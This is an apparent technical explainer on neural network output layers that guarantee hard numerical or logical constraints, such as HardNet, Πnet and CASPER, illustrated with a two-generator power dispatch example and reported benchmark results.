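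Many networks already end in a simple constraint layer. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total of the results. A sigmoid maps a single number to a value between 0 and 1, which a designer can rescale to any other range.

Softmax could divide the 100 MW of demand between the two generators. Equal raw outputs give each generator 50 MW, but if A's raw output is higher by 2, A gets 88 MW, which exceeds its 60 MW limit. Two sigmoids scaled to 0–60 MW keep both generators within their limits, but their outputs may not add up to 100 MW.

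In so small a problem, a designer can work out the feasible set by hand and build the layer around it:

a = 40 + 20 · sigmoid(u), b = 100 − a

Every raw output u now gives a valid schedule. The sigmoid never reaches 1, so the layer never reaches the cheapest schedule, but u = 5 already brings the cost down to 1,803. Nobody can write out the feasible set of a problem with hundreds of variables like this, so larger problems need layers that work directly from the list of constraints.

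### Completion

Equations make some variables redundant. With completion, the network predicts only some of the variables, and the layer computes the rest from the equations. If the network predicts 45 MW for A, then B must supply 55 MW. The schedule (45, 55) is valid but costs 2,100, which is 300 more than the best one.

In general, with n variables and m independent equations Cy = d, the network predicts n − m variables, called y₂ here, and the layer solves for the others:

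y₁ = C₁⁻¹(d − C₂y₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the columns of C that multiply y₁ and y₂. The equations then hold up to rounding error, and the network predicts fewer numbers.

Completion does nothing about inequalities, however. A prediction of 30 MW for A would give B 70 MW. The matrix C₁ must also be invertible, and that can depend on the input. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give an example with an input x and two outputs:

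x · y₁ + (x − 1) · y₂ = 1

At x = 1, y₂ drops out of the equation, so the layer cannot compute it from y₁. At x = 0, the same happens to y₁, so no fixed choice of which variable to predict works for both inputs. Near these inputs, the layer can still compute the missing variable, but it amplifies prediction errors. At x = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in y₁ shifts the computed y₂ by 0.99.

### Projection in a single formula

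Projection corrects all the variables together. From (45, 60), it takes 2.5 MW off each generator, giving the schedule (42.5, 57.5). This costs 2,150, slightly more than the completed schedule. Neither layer accounts for cost, so which one gives the cheaper schedule depends on the starting point. From (45, 50), projection would give the cheaper one.

For a single linear inequality cᵀy ≤ d, the nearest valid point also has a simple formula:

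y − c · max(0, cᵀy − d) / ‖c‖²

With several inequalities, correcting one can break another, and in general no formula gives the nearest point. HardNet gets round this by settling for a valid point that may not be the nearest. It accepts constraints of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A, l and u may all change with the input, and computes

y + A⁺[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Each row of A defines a quantity with a lower and an upper limit. The layer moves each out-of-range quantity exactly to the limit it crossed and leaves the others unchanged. This follows from multiplying the formula by A: the product AA⁺ is the identity matrix, so each correction affects only its own quantity. This works only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so A can't have more rows than there are outputs.

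As first written, the generator problem has three rows, for the sum, A's output and B's output, which is too many for two variables. But when the sum is 100 MW, keeping A between 40 and 60 MW also keeps B within its limits, so two rows are enough. From (45, 60), HardNet then leaves A at 45 MW and corrects the sum, which gives (45, 55). If the designer had limited B instead of A, the layer would have kept B at 60 MW and returned (40, 60), the most expensive feasible schedule. Both versions describe the same feasible set, so the way a designer writes the constraints can change which valid schedule the layer returns.

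Min and Azizan tested HardNet on optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. It satisfied every constraint and came within about 1.3% of the objective value that a conventional solver found. HardNet took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with about 1,180 for the solver. A network trained with penalties took only 0.4 milliseconds but violated all 50 equations.

In another experiment, the constraints also improved accuracy. The researchers trained networks to fit a curve from 50 points in the middle of its range, then tested them over the whole range. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network. When the training points covered the whole range, HardNet's error was 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the plain network. The constraints had helped by supplying information about regions where the network had no data.

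### Falling back on a safe answer

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, object that many realistic problems have more constraints than variables, which HardNet cannot handle. Their design combines two networks. A task network aims for accuracy, and a much simpler "safe" network always gives a valid answer, though not necessarily a good one. The final output lies on the straight line between the two:

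output = (1 − α) · task output + α · safe output

When the task output is already valid, α is zero. Otherwise the layer sets α to the smallest value that satisfies every constraint, which takes one division per violated constraint and no iteration.

Suppose that demand on the generators varies between 80 and 110 MW. Splitting it equally is a safe rule, because each generator supplies between 40 and 55 MW. At a demand of 100 MW, the safe answer is (50, 50). If the task network predicts (80, 50), the method projects this onto the balance equation, which gives (65, 35). A is now 5 MW over its limit, and in the safe answer it is 10 MW under, so the layer moves a third of the way towards the safe answer, to (60, 40).

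The hard part is finding a safe network that is valid for every possible input. Constante Flores and colleagues do this with decision rules, a technique from optimisation under uncertainty. They look for the rule that stays as far as possible from the limits across a whole set of inputs. The general problem is intractable, so they consider only rules that are linear in the input, such as "half of demand". An optimisation solver finds the rule once, before the system is used.

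The guarantee covers only the set of inputs that the designer declared. There may be no linear rule that is safe for all of them, even if each input has a valid answer. When the method finds one, it adds little computation, since the safe network only multiplies the input by one matrix. Constante Flores and colleagues report that the outputs consistently satisfied the constraints on benchmark regression tasks, with accuracy competitive with other methods.

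### Projection by repeated steps

Another way to handle many constraints is to enforce them one at a time and repeat the cycle. With the raw prediction (80, 50), subtracting 15 MW from each generator restores the balance at (65, 35) but leaves A 5 MW over its limit. Cutting A to 60 MW leaves the total 5 MW short, and splitting the shortfall equally gives (62.5, 37.5). Each round halves A's excess in this way, and the schedule approaches (60, 40). Thirteen rounds reduce the excess from 5 MW to below 0.001 MW.

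Πnet, the layer by Grontas and colleagues, uses a refined version of this idea called the Douglas–Rachford algorithm. It alternates between the equations and the limits, but each round also pulls the result back towards the raw prediction, so the steps converge to the valid point nearest that prediction rather than to just any valid point. The output comes from the step that enforces the equations, so it satisfies them but can slightly exceed the limits. Running more steps reduces the excess.

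Both steps must be easy to compute, and extra variables make this possible. If a fuel contract requires 2a + b to stay below 150, the layer introduces a variable c, adds the equation c = 2a + b, and limits c to 150. Every limit then applies to a single variable, so the layer can enforce it by clipping.

Πnet requires the feasible set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two valid points contains only valid points. Unlike HardNet, it does not limit the number of constraints. With linear constraints, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. For other convex sets, the general guarantee is much weaker, and halving the error can require doubling the total number of steps.

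The table compares Πnet's median running times with those of conventional solvers. The smaller problems have 100 variables and 100 constraints, and the larger ones have 1,000 of each. The constraints are always linear, so "non-convex" refers only to the objective.

| Problem | Πnet, one problem | Solver, one problem | Πnet, 1,024 problems | Solver, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, convex | 5.5 ms | 0.6 ms | 13 ms | 0.6 s |
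| Large, convex | 6.3 ms | 60 ms | 0.28 s | 62 s |
| Small, non-convex | 5.6 ms | 33 ms | 13 ms | 42 s |
| Large, non-convex | 6.3 ms | 10 s | 0.28 s | 3 hours |

The solver is about nine times faster than the network on one small convex problem, so there is little reason to train a network for that case. The network is better suited to large problems, difficult objectives and big batches, which a graphics processor can handle in parallel. These times exclude training, and the solver's answers are more accurate.

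Much of Πnet's speed comes from details of the implementation. On the large non-convex problems, 50 steps were enough when the program rescaled the equations and tuned its settings, but it needed 350 with tuning alone. When Grontas and colleagues replaced their projection with a general-purpose optimisation layer on the small non-convex problems, the solutions were about equally good, but training took ten minutes instead of four seconds.

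### How gradients pass through the layer

Training the network with the layer in place requires computing how a small change in the raw prediction would change the final output. Ordinary differentiation is enough for a formula like HardNet's. There are two common approaches for a layer that runs many steps.

Unrolling treats each step as another layer of the network and differentiates through all of them. It is simple, but it requires storing the results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

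Implicit differentiation uses only the end point. Once the steps have converged, one more step Φ changes nothing, so the final state s satisfies s = Φ(s, y), where y is the raw prediction. Differentiating both sides gives a linear equation for the derivative ds/dy:

(I − ∂Φ/∂s) · ds/dy = ∂Φ/∂y

For example, the step s ← s/2 + y/2 converges to s = y. The equation becomes (1 − ½) · ds/dy = ½, so ds/dy = 1, which matches the derivative of s = y. Differentiating through three unrolled steps would give 0.875, because the steps have not fully converged.

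Πnet uses implicit differentiation and approximately solves the resulting linear equation in another short series of steps. The method assumes that the derivative exists, which it does not at the corners of a feasible set. Grontas and colleagues leave a full analysis of such points to future work, but in their tests the approximate gradients quickly approached the values they measured by slightly changing the raw prediction.

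### Directions with no gradient

Projection discards part of the raw prediction, so training receives no gradient for that part. For example, if both generators' raw outputs rise by 1 MW, projection onto the balance equation removes the increase, and the schedule stays the same.

The network can still find the cheapest schedule. An extra megawatt costs 10 from A and 30 from B. Backpropagation through the projection turns these slopes into −10 and 10, so gradient descent raises A and lowers B by equal amounts. Starting from (45, 60), the raw prediction moves to (62.5, 42.5), which projects to the optimal schedule, (60, 40). The raw prediction still adds up to 105 MW. The network has learned which generator is cheaper but not that supply must equal demand, because the loss is computed after the projection and doesn't depend on the raw total.

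Losing gradient directions does more harm at a corner of the feasible set, where all of them are lost. The raw prediction (80, 50) projects to (60, 40), and small changes to the prediction don't move the output. Even if fuel prices change and (40, 60) becomes the best schedule, the gradient is still zero, so the network learns nothing from this example.

HardNet has the same weakness. Its gradient vanishes, for example, when there are as many constraints as outputs and the raw prediction violates all of them. Min and Azizan argue that this is rare in practice, because training uses many examples at once and the other examples keep changing the shared weights. In a small demonstration, a network stopped learning when they trained it on one example, but recovered when they added another. They also suggest training first without the layer, using a penalty on violations, so that fewer raw predictions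 are outside the feasible set when the layer is added.

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* proposes a layer that avoids flat directions. The designer picks an anchor point strictly inside the feasible set. The layer moves from the anchor toward the raw prediction, stopping at the boundary if the prediction lies beyond it, and then multiplies the resulting distance from the anchor by a factor that is always less than 1. Because this factor increases with the raw prediction's distance from the anchor, different raw predictions always give different outputs.

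For the generators, the anchor could be (50, 50). One possible factor is r = 0.1 + 0.9d²/(d² + 100), where d is the change in A's output from the anchor. A raw value of 80 MW for A then becomes 59.1 MW, and 150 MW becomes 59.9 MW. The layer approaches the 60 MW limit but never reaches it, so it can only come close to an optimum on the boundary. The gradient also becomes very small for distant predictions, though never zero. The layer also changes raw values that were already valid, such as 55 MW, which becomes 51.4 MW. It therefore makes sense only if the network trains with it from the start.

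The same paper compares several layers on a ride-sharing task, where a network distributes cars among 150 city zones with a cap on each zone. Orthogonal projection, which moves a prediction to the nearest valid point, met 72% of demand, while soft-radial projection, HardNet, DC3 and RAYEN each met 84%. RAYEN also has flat directions, because it stops at the boundary, so flat directions alone can't explain the poor result of orthogonal projection.

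In a portfolio task that limited each of 11 assets to 25% of the portfolio, soft-radial projection had the highest ratio of return to risk, 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for orthogonal projection. It took 0.8 milliseconds per prediction, while orthogonal projection took 5.8 milliseconds.

### What universal approximation promises

A layer could guarantee validity in a useless way, for example by always returning (50, 50). Universal approximation theorems rule this out. HardNet's theorem applies when inputs come from a closed and bounded region and the matrix A changes continuously with the input. For any continuous function that satisfies the constraints, and any margin of error, some network followed by the layer matches the function to within that margin everywhere in the region.

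The argument is that the layer magnifies the network's error by a factor of at most 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖, which is about 6.2 for the two rows of the generator problem. If the raw prediction is within 0.1 MW of a valid target, the final output is within 0.62 MW of it, and a sufficiently accurate network makes the error as small as desired. With orthogonal projection onto a convex set, the factor is 1, because the nearest valid point is never farther from a valid target than the raw prediction was.

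*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* proves a similar theorem. Constante Flores and colleagues do too, but they assume that the available safe networks can, between them, come close to every valid output, a much stronger requirement than having one safe network.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not whether gradient descent will find them, how large the network must be, or how much data it needs. Orthogonal projection and soft-radial projection both have such a theorem, yet one met 72% of demand in the ride-sharing task and the other 84%. The theorem shows a designer that the layer does not rule out a good solution, but experiments are needed to find out whether training reaches one.

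### Curved and non-convex constraints

Many physical rules are not linear. Power lines lose energy roughly in proportion to the square of the power they carry, so a realistic balance equation contains a squared term. Other rules are not convex. A car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two routes runs into the obstacle.

Donti, Rolnick and Kolter introduced DC3, an early method for such problems, in 2021. It uses completion to satisfy the equations, then takes gradient steps that reduce the violation of the inequalities while keeping the equations satisfied. Suppose the network predicts 30 MW for generator A, so completion gives generator B 70 MW, which is 10 MW over its limit. If each step removes a fifth of the excess, about 1.1 MW remains after ten steps and 0.0001 MW after fifty. The violation reaches zero only in the limit, and even this has been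 proved only for linear constraints.

Grontas and colleagues found that training DC3 with its default settings diverged on problems with 1,000 variables. It learned only after they reduced the step size to 0.00000001, and even then the violations were too large for practical use. FSNet, a 2025 method by Nguyen and Donti, also uses gradient descent to reduce the total violation, according to Goertzen and colleagues, so after a finite number of steps it too can generally guarantee only that the constraints hold within a tolerance.

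Newer methods take larger steps by replacing each curved constraint with a straight-line approximation at the current point. Suppose A's power line loses 0.001a² MW, so the balance becomes a − 0.001a² + b = 100. The schedule (50, 50) then delivers 97.5 MW. Near this point, an extra megawatt from A delivers 0.9 MW, while one from B delivers a full megawatt. The smallest correction that satisfies the approximate constraint gives (51.24, 51.38), which is 0.0015 MW short. A second step reduces the shortfall to less than a billionth of a megawatt.

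HardNet++, by Goertzen and colleagues, applies HardNet's formula to such approximations, with one change. HardNet never moves a quantity that is already within its limits, and with curved constraints this can stop it from ever reaching the feasible set. HardNet++ therefore adds a damping term ε to the matrix it inverts:

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(yₖ)

J holds the slopes of all the constraints, and r measures how far each one is out of range. Damping lets the steps move satisfied quantities slightly. It also makes the matrix invertible for any number of constraints, but each step corrects less. With ε = 0.3, the first step on the power-line balance alone would leave a shortfall of 0.36 MW instead of 0.0015 MW.

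Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total violation shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, so enough steps will bring it below any chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that the constraints are smooth and that the steps never reach a point where the constraints are violated but no small move reduces the violation. This may be hard to check for a complicated non-convex problem.

In one experiment, a network planned ten moves of a simulated system with limits on its controls and a quadratic limit on its state. After 500 steps of the layer, the controls exceeded their limit of 1 by at most 0.004, and the objective was on average 0.6% worse than the optimum. Because the quadratic limit was convex, this result is weak evidence of how the layer would handle obstacles and other non-convex constraints.

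Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *DiffSlack*, test a harder case, planning a car's path under 200 nonlinear inequalities for collisions, curvature and the spacing of points along the path. Their layer turns each inequality into an equation by adding a squared "slack" variable, which stands for the room left before the limit. For generator A, the rule a ≤ 60 becomes

a − 60 + s² = 0

If this equation holds exactly, a cannot exceed 60, because s² is never negative. At 45 MW, the correct value of s² is 15. If the layer started with s = 0, the equation would be off by 15 MW even though 45 MW is within the limit. The slope of s² is zero at s = 0, so the straight-line approximation could correct the error only by raising A to 60 MW. To avoid such needless changes, the network predicts the slack variables along with the path.

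The layer stops when the equations hold to within a tolerance or when it reaches its step limit. It is proven to converge only if the prediction starts close enough to the feasible set, and may fail if it starts too far away. Training therefore begins with penalties that bring the raw predictions closer, and the layer is added only in a second stage. Wang and colleagues report that the method planned successful paths more often than DC3 and *ENFORCE* in comparable time, and that a real vehicle could follow them.

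### Constraint types, guarantees and costs

The guarantees below assume a non-empty feasible set, and "exact" ignores rounding errors.

| Layer | Constraints | Guarantee | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Positive shares with a fixed sum | Exact | Negligible |
| Completion | Equations solvable for the chosen variables | Exact for equations, none for inequalities | One linear solve for linear equations |
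| HardNet | Linear, with independent rows, no more than the number of outputs | Exact | One formula, with a matrix to invert |
| Decision-rule network | Linear, any number | Exact for the declared set of inputs, if a safe rule exists | A second, very simple network and one division per violated constraint |
| Soft-radial projection | Convex, with a known interior point | Exact, but boundary optima only in the limit | One formula for linear limits, a one-dimensional search otherwise |
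| Πnet | Convex | Exact for equations, up to a tolerance for limits | Typically 50 or more steps |
| DC3 | Nonlinear | In the limit, and proved only for linear constraints | Completion and ten correction steps by default |
| FSNet | Nonlinear | Up to a tolerance at best after finitely many steps | Repeated gradient steps |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear and smooth | Up to any chosen tolerance, under the conditions of the proof | 500 steps in the experiment, each with a linear solve |
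| DiffSlack | Nonlinear inequalities | Up to a tolerance, if the raw prediction starts close enough | Repeated linear solves that grow with the number of constraints |

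## Output layers for logical constraints

A logical constraint concerns discrete choices, such as whether a label is on or off, a shape is a circle or a square, or a route goes left or right. The feasible set then consists of separate points with no valid outputs between them, so a layer can't reach it by slightly adjusting the raw prediction, as the layers for numerical constraints do.

One workaround is to treat each label as a number between 0 and 1, satisfy the rule numerically and then round. For the rule "exactly one of three labels is on", the three numbers must sum to 1. The prediction (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) meets this requirement, but rounding switches all three labels off. The designer could switch on the label with the largest number instead, but routes have no such easy fix. A route treated the same way can be split 40%, 35% and 25% across three roads. The numbers balance at every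 junction, but rounding removes all three roads. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LinSATNet*, built a layer for linear constraints with non-negative coefficients on numbers of this kind. They note that it does not cover Boolean satisfiability, the general problem of finding on/off values that make a logical formula true.

Another approach is to compute probabilities for whole outputs, which needs no rounding. This requires summing the probabilities of all valid label combinations, and each extra label doubles the number of combinations to consider. No known method computes this sum quickly for every rule.

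### Keeping only the valid combinations

The semantic probabilistic layer, by Ahmed and colleagues, gives every invalid output a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability the network gives to the whole output y, and c is 1 if y is valid and 0 if not. Z is the total probability of all valid outputs, so dividing by it makes the results sum to 1.

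Take the rule "exactly one label is on" again, with label probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The valid combinations have a total probability of 0.572, and the layer divides the probability of each by this total:

- only the first label: 0.504 / 0.572 = 0.881
- only the second: 0.054 / 0.572 = 0.094
- only the third: 0.014 / 0.572 = 0.024

The semantic loss uses the same total only as a penalty during training, whereas the layer applies it to every prediction, so an invalid output is impossible whatever the weights. The layer also allows uncertain predictions. For the blurred traffic light, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 become a probability of 0.5 for red alone and 0.5 for green alone, so training does not push the network towards a confident guess.

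Rescaling does not solve every problem with independent labels. Suppose a driver can take the north road or the south road, and can also switch between them halfway. If the best route is equally likely to be north all the way or south all the way, a network that separately scores each road 0.5 for each half still gives half of the probability to routes that switch. Rescaling does not exclude those routes because they are valid. Ahmed and colleagues therefore allow q to be a weighted mixture of several sets of label probabilities, so that one set can represent the north route and another the south.

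On the 4×4 grid paths, the layer raised the share of completely correct outputs from 5.6% for the plain network to 37.6%, and all its outputs were valid. On the 12×12 Warcraft maps, 78.2% of its routes matched the labelled route exactly, compared with 55.0% for the plain network and 59.4% with the semantic loss. Accuracy on individual labels fell slightly, from 97.7% to 96.3%. A plausible reason is that when the layer gets a route wrong, it returns another complete route, which differs from the right one in many cells.

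### Compiling the rule into a circuit

Like the semantic loss, the layer compiles the rule into a circuit to avoid listing every combination. For "exactly one of three", the circuit can branch on the first label. If that label is on, the other two must be off, which contributes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. If it is off, exactly one of the other two must be on, which contributes 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.068. The total is 0.572, as before.

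The saving grows with the number of labels. At each label, the circuit only has to track whether an earlier label is on, so a hundred labels need about 200 branching points, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Other rules require the circuit to keep track of more. For a row of a Sudoku grid, it has to track which digits have already appeared. There are 512 possible sets of digits, far fewer than the 362,880 valid rows. For a path across a grid, it has to track how the pieces drawn so far connect, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the width of the grid. Ahmed and colleagues put the size of their circuit for 12×12 Warcraft maps at 10¹⁰, so even one pass through it takes a lot of computation.

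Konathala and colleagues could not train a semantic probabilistic layer on maps of the same size within their limit of five seconds per training example. This is consistent with the earlier result because they described the path differently, with a separate yes/no variable for every possible move at every step. The amount of computation depends on how the designer writes the rule as well as on the rule itself.

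### Correcting labels in a class hierarchy

Some rules are simple enough that a layer can correct the labels directly. The standard example is a class hierarchy, such as the one in the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues, where sharks and trout are both fish.

*Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) introduced C-HMCNN, which enforces the rule that anything in a subclass also belongs to the parent class. It replaces each class's score with the highest score among that class and all its subclasses. If the raw scores are 0.7 for shark, 0.2 for trout and 0.4 for fish, the fish score becomes 0.7. A class can never score lower than one of its subclasses, so the rule holds at any threshold.

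Training through this layer with an ordinary loss can teach the network the wrong thing. Suppose an image shows a fish that is not a shark, and the raw scores are 0.3 for shark and 0.1 for fish. The layer outputs 0.3 for fish, taken from the shark score. The raw fish score doesn't affect the output, so it gets no gradient. The fish term of the loss pushes the shark score up with a slope of 1/0.3 (about 3.3), while the shark term pushes it down with a slope of 1/0.7 (about 1.4). A small training step therefore raises the shark score, even though the image doesn't show a shark.

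The problem worsens in deep hierarchies. If a wrong class has ten correct ancestors that all take their scores from it, the ordinary loss lowers the wrong class's score only when that score is above 0.91. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss so that a correct class can take its score only from subclasses that are also correct. With this change, the shark score in the example falls and the raw fish score rises.

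C-HMCNN had the best results on 17 of 20 datasets, most of them about gene functions, some with more than 4,000 classes. However, the guarantee doesn't determine which valid answer the network gives. Ahmed and colleagues compared C-HMCNN with a richer layer, the semantic probabilistic layer, on 12 datasets. Both always produced valid outputs, but the semantic probabilistic layer got the full set of labels right more often on 11 of the datasets. For images of microalgae, it did so 58.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for C-HMCNN.

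### Correcting labels in a fixed order

A hierarchy can't express exclusions, such as the rule that a shark is not a trout. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's layer to more general rules, as long as no label depends, through a chain of rules, on its own negation. A later version, CCN+, appeared in 2024. Konathala and colleagues describe these layers as clamping each score into an interval the rules permit.

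In the fish example, suppose the raw scores are 0.7 for shark, 0.6 for trout and 0.4 for fish, and the layer handles them in that order:

1. Shark stays at 0.7.
2. Trout may be at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so it falls from 0.6 to 0.3.
3. Fish must be at least as high as shark, so it rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

With a threshold of 0.5, the output is "shark, fish". If the layer started with fish instead, fish would stay at 0.4, shark and trout could be at most 0.4, and the image would get no label. Both outputs obey the rules, so the order the designer chooses can determine which one the system gives.

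CCN+ works with yes/no labels. A variable with many possible values, such as a traveller's position on a map, needs one label for each value, so the number of labels and rules grows quickly. In tests by Konathala and colleagues, CCN+ needed 9.9 GB of memory on the 12×12 Warcraft maps and exceeded the time limit on 30×30 maps.

### How CASPER works

CASPER, the layer by Konathala and colleagues, also fixes variables in order, but it directly handles variables that can take many values. Its first stage runs once, before the system is used, and the other two run for each prediction.

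**Compiling the rules.** Fixing variables one at a time can lead to a dead end. Suppose the network must name the colour, size and shape of an object in that order, under two rules: yellow objects are circles, and big objects are squares. If the layer chooses "yellow" and then "big", no shape is left. To prevent this, CASPER works backwards from the last variable and looks for rules that can conflict. Here the two rules become:

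- the shape is a circle, or the colour is not yellow
- the shape is a square, or the size is small

No shape is both a circle and a square, so the colour is not yellow, the size is small, or both. This inference is called resolution. The layer adds the result as a new rule about colour and size, then repeats the process for each remaining variable. Any contradiction among the original rules shows up at the end.

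**Choosing values.** For each prediction, the layer goes through the variables from first to last and gives each one the highest-scoring value that the rules allow, given its earlier choices. If it has chosen "yellow", the new rule leaves only "small", and the first rule then leaves only "circle".

This is fast, but it can miss the most probable valid output. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

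- colour: yellow 0.6, red 0.4
- size: big 0.7, small 0.3
- shape: square 0.5, circle 0.3, triangle 0.2

CASPER picks yellow first and ends with a small yellow circle, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. A big red square is also valid and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14. A semantic probabilistic layer that compared whole outputs would choose the square.

The layer also adjusts the probabilities, because training needs them to agree with the chosen value. In the published example, an object must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. The layer averages the probabilities of yellow and every colour that scored at least as high, then puts yellow ahead by a small margin, here 0.01. Yellow becomes (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.405, the colour that had 0.5 becomes 0.395, and the third stays at 0.2.

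In this example, the result is the exact projection, the nearest set of probabilities in which yellow leads by that margin. In other cases, CASPER's formula changes the probabilities more than necessary. If the required value has probability 0.1 and the others have 0.7 and 0.2, the exact projection gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), ignoring the small margin. The formula gives all three values a third each, because 0.2 is also higher than 0.1. But the formula avoids a sorting step. A version that called a general-purpose optimisation solver took 815 seconds per round of training on sums of 256 digits, compared with 62 seconds for the formula.

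Konathala and colleagues prove that the formula and the exact projection both keep the value the layer has picked, so the projection affects training but not the final labels. Like other projections, averaging also removes some directions of the gradient. The researchers restore those directions by adding a penalty on the distance between the raw and adjusted probabilities. The penalty raised the share of optimal Warcraft paths by about one percentage point.

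### Why the output always satisfies the rules

The proof goes through the variables in order. Suppose the values chosen so far satisfy all the compiled rules about them. Each remaining rule permits some set of values for the next variable. If these sets had no value in common, compilation would have added a rule forbidding the earlier choices, so they would break a compiled rule, contradicting the assumption. So a permitted value always exists, and the layer picks one.

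The argument holds for any network, any input and any order of variables, as long as the rules don't contradict one another.

### What compilation costs

The time needed to compile the rules is at most proportional to

(r + n) · k^(w + 1)

where r is the number of rules, n is the number of variables and k is the largest number of values a variable can take. The exponent contains w, which Konathala and colleagues call the conflict width. It is the largest number of earlier variables that any variable is linked to, including links that come from the rules added during compilation.

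A chain in which each variable depends only on the one before has a width of 1, however long it is. In Sudoku, every cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others. The last cell in any order therefore has 20 linked cells before it, so the width is at least 20 and the bound exceeds 10²⁰ operations. A better program cannot remove the difficulty in general, because compiling the rules also determines whether they can all hold at once, which is an NP-complete problem.

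The researchers therefore changed the rules in two of their three tasks to keep the width small. CASPER's guarantee in each task depends on these changes.

### Warcraft: valid walks

A rule that describes a path through links between neighbouring cells has a width that grows with the side of the map. Konathala and colleagues instead describe a walk, with one variable for the traveller's position at each step. The layer enforces these rules:

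- The walk starts in the top-left corner.
- Each step goes to a cell directly above, below, left or right.
- The walk reaches the bottom-right corner by the last step and then stays there.

Each position depends only on the previous one, so the width is 1. The rules let the walk revisit cells, because forbidding this would link every step to every other. The researchers remove the loops before scoring. On a 3×3 map with cells numbered 0 to 8, row by row, the walk 0, 1, 4, 3, 0, 3, 6, 7, 8 becomes 0, 3, 6, 7, 8. The rules do not require the path to have a low total weight.

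Even this version initially took 32.1 hours to compile for 30×30 maps. The researchers cut this to about 16 minutes by removing impossible positions before compiling, such as cells too far away to reach in the steps taken so far or too far from the goal to finish in time.

The table gives the share of test maps on which each method found a valid path and a minimum-cost path. DeepProbLog, another exact method, computes probabilities over logic programs. Scallop, DeepSoftLog and CTSketch are approximate.

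| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Optimal, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Optimal, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| DeepProbLog | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | Timed out | Timed out |
| Scallop | 66.1% | 63.6% | Timed out | Timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
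| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Here, the three approximate methods use the path rule only during training. Nothing forces their final outputs to connect, so their low validity is unsurprising. CASPER's main advantage over CCN+ is that it can run on the larger maps.

Most of its valid paths on those maps are not optimal, but 40.5% have a path cost at most 10% above that of the best path. The order of choices does not seem to be the main obstacle. In a related experiment with a network that predicted a position for each step, about 7% of the 30×30 walks were optimal. An exact search over that network's probabilities, limited to paths that only go down or right, did no better, at 6.3%. Konathala and colleagues conclude that the network's estimates of the terrain are too imprecise to tell similar routes apart.

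On small maps, comparing whole outputs may still be worthwhile. CASPER's paths matched the labelled path exactly on 73.9% of 12×12 maps, up from 58.5% for the plain network. In an earlier experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the semantic probabilistic layer reached 78.2%, up from 55.0%. The comparison is only rough because the experiments were separate.

### Digit sums: consistent but not necessarily right

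In the second task, a network reads between 2 and 1,024 handwritten digits and predicts both the digits and their sum. The predicted digits must add up to the predicted sum. If the network reads a 3 as an 8 and predicts a sum that is 5 too high, the output satisfies the constraint but is wrong.

DeepProbLog, CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer handled sums of two digits with slightly higher accuracy than CASPER, but timed out on sums of 16. The table shows how often CASPER and two approximate methods that could run at every size predicted the correct sum. The last column gives the chance of reading every digit correctly if each is read with 99.5% accuracy.

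| Digits | CASPER | CTSketch | A-NeSI | All digits right at 99.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| 16 | 84.5% | 82.4% | 27.8% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 52.9% | 51.7% | 12.9% | 72.6% |
| 256 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

CASPER's lead over CTSketch is small, and at 64 and 1,024 digits it is within the variation between training runs. The guarantee also matters less here than on the maps, because CTSketch reads the digits and then adds them with ordinary arithmetic, so its sum always matches its digits too. When one part of the output can be calculated simply from the others, a designer can ensure validity by doing that calculation, much as completion does for equations.

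In a harder version, the network adds two long numbers, and the rule applies column by column with a carry. With 100-digit numbers, DeepSoftLog got 28.0% of the sums exactly right and CASPER got 13.8%. DeepSoftLog relies on a hand-designed procedure for carrying digits. With 256-digit numbers, it timed out and CASPER got 0.6% right.

### Sudoku: 27 separate guarantees

The third task starts from a Sudoku grid with handwritten clues. One network reads the clues and another fills in the board. CASPER then corrects the result, another network erases cells that look unreliable, and a conventional logic solver completes the grid.

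Compiling the rules for a whole Sudoku board is infeasible, so CASPER enforces "no digit appears twice" separately on each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes. Every cell belongs to three of these groups, and a correction that satisfies the row's constraint may violate the column's. The theorem therefore covers each group on its own but doesn't guarantee a valid board.

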